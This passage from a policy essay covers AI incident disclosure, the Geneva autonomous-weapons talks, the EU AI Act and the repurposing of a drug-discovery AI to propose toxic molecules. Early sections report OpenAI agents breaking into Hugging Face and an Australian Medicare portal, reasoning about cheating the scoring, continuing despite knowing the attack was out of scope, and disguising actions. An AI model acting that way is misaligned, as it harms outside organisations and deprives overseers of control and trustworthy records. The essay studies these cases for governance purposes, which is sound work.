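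They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included each agent's "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, but OpenAI supplied a much broader set after they pointed out the gaps. A shorter visit would have left them with a less complete account, and they could not have known how much was missing.

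About 1,200 agents used the board and roughly 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could get credit for tasks they could not solve. They could already work out the hidden codes by cheating, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the scoring system to read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had not set up that check. Some agents also acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but carried on. Agents disguised some of their actions in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, though only in small and obvious experiments.

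The investigators could not question the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it, reportedly for its own researchers too. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data. There was so much text that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught it making mistakes and admit that they could not rule out deliberate deception. They found no sign that agents had altered the records on a large scale, but this remained possible because agents had gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems the day before OpenAI copied the message board.

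The limits on scope matter more for accountability. The investigators and OpenAI agreed to exclude the events in May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, how the behaviour arose in training, the quality of OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes. As a result, only OpenAI has explained why it failed to act on its warnings. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the outside report, and it removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

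That missing context has some bearing on the model's purpose. In July, OpenAI called the model "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), while the August report describes a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The July wording may have been imprecise, but outsiders have no way to check.

Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in again. They write that this influenced some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. On 28 July, the day before the first visit, METR had called for fuller inquiries than this. The Decoder reports that METR wanted independent researchers to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and to judge whether a developer's fixes would work, and accepted that this could take weeks or months. The terms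 agreed with OpenAI excluded both subjects.

### The Medicare portal

While searching for similar incidents, OpenAI found one that had happened before the Hugging Face attack. On 18 June an internal agent was researching public spending on medicine. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read internal files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI and the Australian government both say it did not reach patients' records.

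OpenAI found the incident on 11 August and emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the break-in, then knew about it for another 30 while the portal's owner did not. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

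The government was then slow to act as well. OpenAI had emailed an inbox where the public can report security flaws at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts that a minister released to parliament on 23 November, shows that staff took almost 36 hours to read the email. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York on 23 September.

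This counts against governments more directly than the earlier evidence about evaluators does. Britain and the United States may fail to see a dangerous model because a company will not show it to them, but Australia failed to notice an agent breaking into its own server. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese promising to find out why government systems had missed the break-in. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The comparison with Hugging Face is a little unfair, though, because hundreds of agents attacking over a weekend are far easier to detect than one agent looking up statistics before dawn.

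At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and called the company's response "not good enough". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that Sam Altman had declined to attend. When asked why nobody had contacted a minister, Kwon said his colleagues had seen a technical problem and looked for technical counterparts. He promised that OpenAI would notify people at once, even if its information was incomplete.

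Some evidence suggests that it meant this. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the week before the hearing, OpenAI told the state government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Kwon credited new monitoring that raises an alarm if models use the internet in ways they should not during tests. But this was a single notice, sent while Australia was investigating the company, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI usually acts.

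### Other developers' incidents

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. The timing suggests that the attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to look for such cases. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian hearing that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" after that attack and found no Australian cases.

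Meta has also disclosed an incident. Google confirmed one only after a press report. In that incident, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to the Ukrainian news report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* from bzh.life.

| Incident | Date | Who brought it to light | Time to disclosure | When a government learned of it |
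|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI agents) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 5 days by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI | By 16 July, from Hugging Face's report to law enforcement |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI agent) | 18 June | OpenAI, in a later review | 84 days to the government, about 14 weeks to the public | 10 September by email; prime minister's office nine days later |
| New South Wales (OpenAI) | About the end of September | OpenAI | Within 48 hours to the state government | Within 48 hours |
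| Three organisations (Anthropic models) | From April | Anthropic | Three to four months for the earliest | – |
| Three companies (Google's Gemini) | May | A press report, which Google then confirmed | – | – |
| Meta's incident | – | Meta | – | – |

Hugging Face, the victim of one of the attacks, deserves more credit than advocates of private governance usually give victims. It had no special access to OpenAI's model and no duty to publish, but it monitored its own systems and disclosed what it found. OpenAI uncovered the Medicare break-in during the review that followed. OpenAI's own alert on 19 July might have led to the same review, but after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI could not have kept the matter quiet for long.

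The table can include only incidents that somebody noticed and admitted. It probably understates the total, because OpenAI revealed six further cases of misbehaving agents in September and, Information Age reports, has notified more than 100 organisations. The table also does not rule out governments noticing first. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded unsanctioned actions by agents in July, but in a test it was running itself.

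### Coordinated disclosure and the delays it could shorten

A proposal from June 2024, more than a year before these events, described how such warnings might be shared. It called for coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, loosely modelled on how security researchers handle software flaws. Those researchers report a flaw to whoever can fix it before telling the public, so that the fix can come first.

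In the 2024 scheme, "finders" would report evidence that a model could do something dangerous. Most finders would be developers, though outside researchers could report too. The reports, some mandatory and some voluntary, would go to a coordinator, a US government office designated by Congress. The coordinator would sort them and pass the serious ones to "defenders", which would include companies and government agencies, with each agency leading on a type of risk. Agencies would judge the likely impact and secure whatever was vulnerable. AI developers would limit the immediate danger and help build countermeasures. Cloud companies could tighten security, keep records and, if necessary, help enforce restrictions.

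The proposal concerned capabilities rather than incidents like those of 2026, but its definition of a dual-use capability includes powerful hacking and the evasion of human control. Agents that had taken over a server inside OpenAI by early July would have met the definition on both counts.

OpenAI's behaviour that month shows why a separate route might help. On 6 July, a day after it found the takeover, it told the maker of the compromised software about the flaw the agents had used. The industry has an established procedure for reporting flaws, but it had none for warning other companies that the agents themselves were the problem. In September, OpenAI similarly reported the Medicare break-in as a "security vulnerability" to an inbox for bug reports. A coordinator with a known telephone number and someone on duty would have been a better recipient in both cases.

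A working scheme could have removed most of the 30 days between OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare break-in and its notice, if the rules set a deadline. That delay was potentially dangerous. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, has said that attackers now exploit a newly detected flaw within about 10 hours, down from about two and a half years. If that is even roughly right, anyone else who found the hole in the portal had ample time to use it. The scheme could also have shortened the nine-day delay inside the Australian government, although a US office would have needed an arrangement for passing warnings abroad.

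Hugging Face would have gained less. It could have asked a coordinator on 13 or 14 July whether any developer was running hacking tests, which might have identified OpenAI several days earlier, but the agents had already done the damage by then. A report from OpenAI in late June might have prevented the damage, but OpenAI's staff did not think the matter serious enough to stop a test, so they probably would not have reported it.

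No reporting scheme would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the Medicare break-in. The remedy is better monitoring. Unless the law also requires companies to search for break-ins, a duty to report could even discourage them from looking, since they would only have to report what they find.

The opposite danger is too many reports. OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs, and agents commonly take forbidden shortcuts. The 2024 proposal warned that firms afraid of punishment might flood the coordinator with reports. A narrow trigger for reporting would help, such as any unauthorised access to an outside system or any takeover of an internal one. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report by 5 July, six days before the attack.

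### Duties to report since the incidents

On 10 November the Australian government published and accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had ordered in September. It did not publish the review's findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes, so outsiders still cannot read the review's explanation of why nobody in government noticed the break-in. One recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", but the review created no new duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

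The government plans legislation in 2027, with a regulator that could test models independently and impose penalties. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies should receive some protection if they disclose incidents promptly, which is sensible because fear of punishment can discourage disclosure. It also reports that the agent broke no current law. The police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime, so no court has tested that conclusion. Officials are considering a new offence of failing to prevent such break-ins.

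OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report on the review, observes that disclosure is for now entirely up to the companies. This is a fair description of Australia, where the length of any future deadline is still undecided, but it is not true everywhere. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and some US states have passed reporting laws.

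## The Geneva weapons talks and the EU AI Act

Australia plans to legislate in 2027 in response to a break-in in June 2026. According to the argument for private governance, such lags are normal (premise 2) and politics causes many of them (premise 3). Two much longer attempts to write rules test both claims. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2013 and still have no treaty. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021. Violations of some parts can now lead to heavy fines, while other parts have been delayed by a year or more.

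### A convention that any member can block

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving the strike. Once someone activates it, its sensors and a stored description of the target determine what it hits, so the user may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The Turkish outlet Anews points out that the operator of a remotely piloted drone may make all these decisions, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI. AI increases the risk because it can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain. The UN human rights office also warns that armed groups and criminals could get hold of autonomous weapons.

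The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states adopted in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Separate agreements, called protocols, set the rules for particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Campaigners want a new protocol on autonomous weapons. The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. They hold a review conference every five years and shorter meetings in between, while a group of governmental experts does the drafting.

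The consensus rule is defensible because the states that build the most advanced weapons would probably ignore a treaty that others wrote over their objections, and a ban that applied only to countries without the weapons would protect few people. The rule keeps Russia and the United States in the talks, but it also lets either of them block an agreement for years.

### The talks from 2013 to 2026

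Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups, began campaigning in 2012, and the UN put autonomous weapons on its agenda in late 2013. By 2018 the coalition had 75 member organisations in 32 countries. Mercado Militar's *Potencias bloquean conversaciones formales sobre los "robots asesinos"* reports that Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia led the opposition to formal negotiations during a week of talks that year. The campaign counted 26 countries in favour of a complete ban, but delegates had not yet agreed on what a fully autonomous weapon was.

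At the review conference of December 2021, Russia, the United States, India and Israel did the most to prevent negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). By then, forty countries had called for new law. The United States proposed spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct, which few others wanted. The conference told the experts to consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures, and gave them ten days of meetings in 2022.

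The treaty's supporters also went to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, so no single state can block it. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, jointly called for a treaty by 2026. The Assembly's disarmament committee then approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* lists Russia and India among the opponents and China and Israel among those abstaining.

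Weeks later, the Convention's members gave their experts three more years and a new task, to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Stop Killer Robots complained, in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*, that this kept the Convention's ambitions low until the year by which Guterres wanted a finished treaty.

Some of the obstruction was over procedure and had little to do with weapons. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting unless observers were restricted, so the meeting went ahead informally. Varella (2024) says in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that Russia had obstructed campaigners at earlier meetings too. A year later, the Eastern European states gave up their turn to nominate a president for the 2026 review conference.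 Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* suggests that few delegations wanted to chair a meeting that others might block on procedural grounds.

The experts finished their report on time, in early September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years and many informal consultations. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had kept them working on a single draft, which he revised as they went. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he told delegates that the agreed text described what an autonomous weapon is, required human judgement and control, and set out measures to reduce risk and establish responsibility. This was progress for a group that had been unable to define its subject in 2018.

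In the text's last week, Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to provisions with wide support, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The final version dropped ethics, the design and development of weapons, and explicit references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute to a text three years in the making.

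### The review conference of November 2026

Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots went into the conference seeking a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations.

The conference opened on Monday 16 November and ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Russia began by demanding limits on the participation of the European Union and nongovernmental organisations. It accused the EU of politicising the talks, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*, a Russian account of the Guardian's reporting. The conference cancelled some formal meetings because of the dispute and never carried out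 the review of existing protocols for which it is named.

Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. RBC-Ukraine, also drawing on the Guardian, adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, while Ukraine, China and Iran were among the states willing to support a new protocol. Ukraine has more battlefield experience with autonomous drones than almost any other state, so the division was not simply between states that have such weapons and states that do not.

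Diplomats told the Guardian that, among the opponents, Russia had deliberately dragged out the discussions, while the American delegation looked for a statement that everybody could accept. American officials said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, though they would not accept a treaty on it.

The agreement gives the experts another mandate, for 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. In 2028 they are to recommend whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, settled for "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". English-language reports also give the word as "elaborate", which states had used in 2021.

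Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be judged favourably or unfavourably. Guterres had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026, and Nakamitsu stressed that a binding one was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, much as it had after the 2021 conference. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down and said the delay put civilians at risk.

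The wording of the mandates gives Nakamitsu some support. The 2021 mandate concerned "possible measures", the 2023 mandate concerned "elements of an instrument", and the new one concerns an instrument. But each step took two or three years, and Austria's delegate had warned in September that another round of deliberation would settle none of the remaining disputes. The critics are right on the most important point, because after 13 years no state has accepted any new legal obligation from these talks.

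### What campaigners won and what they could not win

It is hard to say how much of the progress the campaign caused, because sympathetic governments were working for the same ends. Stop Killer Robots did start campaigning before the UN took up the issue. It has also kept a public count of where governments stand, which makes it harder for a delegation to claim that opinion is evenly divided. By August 2026 it counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, 2026). That is more than the roughly 100 at the conference, perhaps because some supporters are not parties to the Convention and others did not speak.

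Campaigners and the Red Cross also helped to shape the draft rules. In den Bosch credited the ICRC, civil society and academics with bringing expertise to the drafting, and the ICRC sent detailed comments on the text. In a working paper from August 2026, the ICRC praised the draft but said it lacked several critical elements. The ICRC wants states to prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can predict and weapons that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. A ban on weapons that target people was not under discussion. The experts then deleted the word "predictability", but the final text still requires that people be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects.

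The General Assembly votes may be the campaign's best result. The number of states in favour has barely changed, with 164 in 2023 and 163 in the committee vote of October 2026, but the resolutions now call for more. The 2023 resolution mainly requested a report on governments' views. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which passed by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions, urged the experts to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations". According to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews, the 2026 text calls on states to negotiate an instrument. Diplomats had diluted an earlier version. In a 2024 statement to the Convention's members, Stop Killer Robots complained that a small number of states, most with an interest in developing the weapons, had drastically lowered that year's ambition.

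These votes do not bind Russia or the United States, and the campaign could not change either government's position. Stop Killer Robots says the organisers of the November conference excluded civil society and observers from many of the discussions.

States can get around the consensus rule through Article 8 of the Convention, which lets any state propose a conference to negotiate a protocol. The UN must convene the conference if a majority of the parties, currently 65, agrees. By September, 70 had said they supported a move to negotiations, which would be enough if they all voted for a conference. However, endorsing negotiations in a speech commits a government to much less than holding them over the objections of the United States and Russia. States could also negotiate outside the Convention, as they did to ban antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. Stop Killer Robots says the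 choice of forum matters less than starting, which is sensible advice for governments that want a treaty but does not bring in the others.

### The AI Act's timetable

For most EU laws, the Commission proposes a text, the European Parliament and the member states' governments amend it, and a large enough majority of governments can outvote the rest. This explains why the EU had a law three years after the first proposal, while the Geneva talks had produced only a draft after 13 years. The two processes also differ in scope, because the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

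The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. It contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while governments and Parliament were still working on the text. Parliament added duties for the underlying models in June 2023, negotiators reached a deal that December, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties were to start in stages, and in July 2026 the EU postponed some of them.

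| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |

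The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models five years and four months after it proposed the Act. This delay is strong evidence for premise 2, since the models the Commission can now investigate did not exist at the time of the proposal. But a quicker law might have been worse, because legislators would have had less time to notice that the technology had changed. If the EU had adopted the 2021 text within a year, the Act would have missed general-purpose models and needed amending almost at once.

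The EU kept the AI Act's deadlines for the most capable models but postponed those for hiring software and lifts. This was the right choice for dual-use risk, since a frontier model is more likely to help someone attack a network than a program that ranks job applications is. The EU's AI Office could therefore send its first binding requests for information on schedule. People wrongly rejected by hiring software will wait longer for the Act's protection.

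### Writing the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but it does not say in detail how. A voluntary Code of Practice provides that detail. Developers that follow the code can show more easily that they comply with the law, while those that refuse to sign must convince the Commission by other means. This combination of private participation and public enforcement is close to what supporters of private governance as a complement to state regulation propose.

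The AI Office appointed independent experts, mostly academics, to chair the groups drafting the code, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern AI. Nearly 1,000 companies, researchers, civil society groups and others took part. Drafting began in September 2024, and the chairs published three drafts for comment. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

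The participants did not have equal influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, reported in April 2025 that model developers had workshops with the chairs that other participants did not get. Between the first draft and the last, large-scale discrimination also disappeared from the short list of risks that every signatory must assess. The list kept chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Industry had pressed for a narrower code, but the timing does not prove that this pressure caused the change, and some safety researchers would have chosen a similar list.

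Most leading developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is still subject to the Act, which is the main advantage of this arrangement over a purely private code.

Lobbying had more visible effects on the Act itself. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials the year before that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. The final law does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models and wanted the companies to follow codes of conduct instead. France had a promising developer, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The deal reached the following month kept binding duties but relied heavily on the code of practice to explain what they require. The companies thus helped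 to weaken the public rules and then helped to write the details.

### Late standards and the postponement

Companies with high-risk systems were waiting for technical standards. The Act sets broad requirements. For example, training data must be suitable, and people must be able to oversee a system. Standards turn these requirements into procedures that engineers can follow, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. Their members are national standards organisations, which send experts, many of whom work for companies. When the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, none of the standards it had requested were ready.

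The standards bodies had some excuse for being slow. The Commission made its request more than a year before the Act was final, so the experts began work on a text that was still changing. They also needed consensus among competing firms and national delegations, which is seldom quick to reach. The Code of Practice took ten months with a comparable range of interests involved, but its chairs could decide what to write after hearing everyone.

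Private bodies did the slowest part of the work on the Act, which counts against premise 4, that non-state actors act quickly.

The late standards helped cause the postponement but do not fully explain it. A company can comply with the Act without using a standard, though with more expense and less certainty. The Act also allows the Commission to write its own specifications if the standards are late. Public bodies also missed deadlines. The Commission was late with guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and several member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules.

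In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, also called for a two-year pause. The Commission said there would be no pause, but four months later it proposed a delay. Under its proposal, the delay would have ended early if the standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The final law fixed those dates and dropped the link to the standards. Keeping that link would have made more sense if the missing standards had been the only reason to wait. They were a good reason to postpone, but lobbying probably helped make the delay longer and more certain than they required.

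### Six doublings in two years

One way to measure AI progress is by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubled every four months, it would double six times during the experts' new 24-month mandate in Geneva, a 64-fold increase. If models could complete one-hour tasks at the start of 2027, their successors could complete 64-hour tasks, or eight working days' work, by the end of 2028. During the AI Act's 16-month delay for high-risk uses, task length would double four times, a 16-fold increase.

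The result is sensitive to the assumed doubling time. With a doubling every seven months, two years contain about three and a half doublings, and the factor falls to roughly 11. The trend could also slow or stop before 2028.

An AI system that can do tasks 64 times as long as an earlier one could is not 64 times as dangerous. Researchers measure task length mostly on software work, so it is a poor guide to whether a drone can tell a soldier from a farmer in bad light. That depends on sensors, training data and what the enemy does to confuse the drone. Task length also doesn't measure how much humans will let the system do alone.

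A rule tied to a particular level of ability could be out of date before it takes effect. The AI Act faces this problem because it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computing. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law. The Geneva text has less need for such a provision, because a requirement of human control applies however capable the machine becomes. Similarly, the Convention's ban on lasers designed to blind people does not become obsolete when lasers improve.

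The more serious problem with delay in the Geneva talks is that armies buy the weapons in the meantime. Once a military has built its plans and budgets around a weapon, its government has more to lose from a ban, whether or not AI keeps improving.

### Ignorance, procedure and interests

Rules can come late because nobody understands what to regulate, because the procedure is slow, or because somebody powerful opposes them. Premise 2 mostly describes the first of these problems, and non-state actors are best placed to help with it. In 2018 delegates in Geneva disagreed about what an autonomous weapon was. The ICRC, academics and campaigners worked on the question alongside them for years, and by 2026 the states had agreed on a description. In Brussels, developers could have told legislators in 2021 where general-purpose models were heading, and some researchers did warn them. But the companies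 with the best information also had a stake in the answer, as OpenAI's advice about GPT-3 shows.

Non-state actors have less power over procedure. Only states can invoke Article 8 or start a separate treaty, although campaigners can help them find allies and draft the text. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected an American suggestion of spending five years on a mandate and says, according to RBC-Ukraine, that states can agree a treaty in 15 months. The Geneva experts might also have achieved more if they had met for more than ten days a year. In Brussels, companies supply many of the experts who write the standards and could assign more staff time to that work, although a firm that wants the duties to start later has little reason to do so.

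Most of the delay in Geneva now comes from conflicting interests, since diplomats already have a text, a majority and a legal route to negotiations. A government that wants the weapons would have opposed a treaty at any speed, though Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said at the conference that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Campaigners can make such opposition more embarrassing, and may have had some success with governments that care what their voters think of autonomous weapons. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and "big advantages" in the weapons themselves. Better evidence about the risks is unlikely to change that position, and neither the Red Cross nor an AI company has anything to offer Moscow in return for changing it.

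## Researchers who found dangerous uses of their own tools

Diplomats in Geneva still disagree about whether to ban autonomous weapons, but treaties already ban chemical and biological ones. The difficulty with the banned weapons is noticing when a civilian tool makes them easier to design, and acting before somebody misuses it. Scientists noticed this in two well-documented cases. A drug-discovery company published a warning in 2022 and spoke to most governments afterwards. A team led by Microsoft told the US government and the affected companies first, and published in 2025 once it had a fix.

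### An invitation from a Swiss laboratory

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small company in North Carolina that uses AI to look for new medicines. In spring 2021, according to the pitch for Craig's *Widely Available AI Could Have Deadly Consequences*, Spiez Laboratory emailed the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, to ask him to give a talk on how his technology could be misused. The laboratory is the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Ekins's team had recently published a paper on predicting whether chemicals are toxic, which helps drug designers avoid poisons. They admit they had never considered that somebody might want to find poisons instead, even though they had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins.

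Spiez Laboratory has run a conference series on such questions since 2014. In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) explain that the organisers choose speakers whose research could affect the chemical and biological weapons treaties and bring them together with arms control officials. Speakers have to consider what harm their research could do, and many start to see their projects differently. Brackmann and colleagues, who include laboratory staff, found that scientists not realising their work had a harmful use was a more common problem than bad intentions.

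To prepare the talk, the company tested whether its software would propose toxic molecules. In less than six hours, the software generated 40,000 candidates that met the team's threshold. They included the nerve agent VX and many new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons. Nobody made or tested any of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from October 2026, rightly notes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design tool, but not that the molecules were as poisonous as predicted. Anyone who wanted to use one as a weapon would also still have to make it without being killed in the process.

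This experiment began with a question from a government laboratory, Spiez, though people often cite it as a case of scientists warning governments. The company had the software and skill for years but hadn't thought to look for dangerous uses. Officials at Spiez knew what to ask, but would have struggled to find the answer without a company like this one. The case strongly supports premise 4, that non-state actors have access and skill that governments lack, but that access and skill were of little use in finding the danger until somebody outside the company took an interest.

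### What the scientists told and what they left out

Ekins and his colleague Fabio Urbina wrote up the result with Filippa Lentzos, a security scholar at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in March 2022. In a set of slides titled *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins describes how they handled the text. Spiez reviewed and approved it before they submitted it. The team cut some details themselves, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. The reviewers could see the withheld parts of the method in confidence, so they could check the work without giving the public the means to repeat it.

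Publication took five months, and the journal then accidentally released the article before telling the researchers. The text no longer contained the sensitive details, but the mistake could have been serious if the researchers had been relying on a final check before release.

The Swiss government's experts had known about the result since 2021. Other governments seem to have learned of it mostly from the article or the news coverage. Ekins's list of contacts for 2022 starts in March, the month of publication, with the White House science office and the National Security Council. In June he spoke to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, invited him to a workshop in The Hague the same month. A Pentagon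 agency sent him an invitation in August, and the FBI telephoned at some point.

This was roughly what the group had wanted. In *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Lentzos told Scientific American that the research could be a "useful springboard for policy development". King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called it a "wake-up call" for companies using similar software.

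### Whether they should have published

Critics worried that the article was an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. Even without the method, readers learned that the work could be done quickly on an ordinary company's computers, and knowing this can save an imitator a good deal of effort. The press then spread the news far beyond the specialists who needed it. Ekins lists coverage in more than a dozen outlets, from The Economist to National Geographic. In his slides, he also questions whether publication "should have even happened", and advises scientists to weigh the benefits and risks before they start such work, when they can still decide against it.

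Other critics thought the danger was exaggerated. In *A different shade of grey*, Von Csefalvay (2022) called the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", since the world already has plenty of them. Brackmann and colleagues also put the result in context, despite their laboratory's part in the affair. They pointed out that an attacker would find it easier to make a known chemical weapon than to develop a new one, and that a new one would still be illegal because the treaty covers any toxic chemical used as a weapon.

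These two criticisms are hard to reconcile. If the result was of little use to an attacker, publishing it revealed little, while a very useful result would have strengthened the case for warning the field as well as the case for silence. The company was one of hundreds using AI in drug discovery, and no list existed of everyone with comparable software, so a private warning would have missed most of them. There was also no single product to fix, because the danger came from a general ability of this kind of tool. By that point, publishing a version without the sensitive details was probably the researchers' best choice, although not running the full experiment might have been better still.

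It is harder to show that publication made anyone safer. Urbina and colleagues recommended ethics training for scientists, controlled access to models, and a hotline for reporting people who try to develop toxic molecules for no medical reason. They also said they would restrict access to their own future models. Ekins has since expanded these proposals into ten recommendations. His record of talks and meetings shows that officials were interested, but not that other companies changed their practices.

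### How suppliers screen orders for DNA

Biologists usually buy the DNA they need from companies that make it to order. Cells use DNA as instructions for making proteins, and a few proteins are toxins or parts of dangerous viruses. The ordering stage is therefore a good point to stop someone who has a harmful design on a computer and wants to make it.

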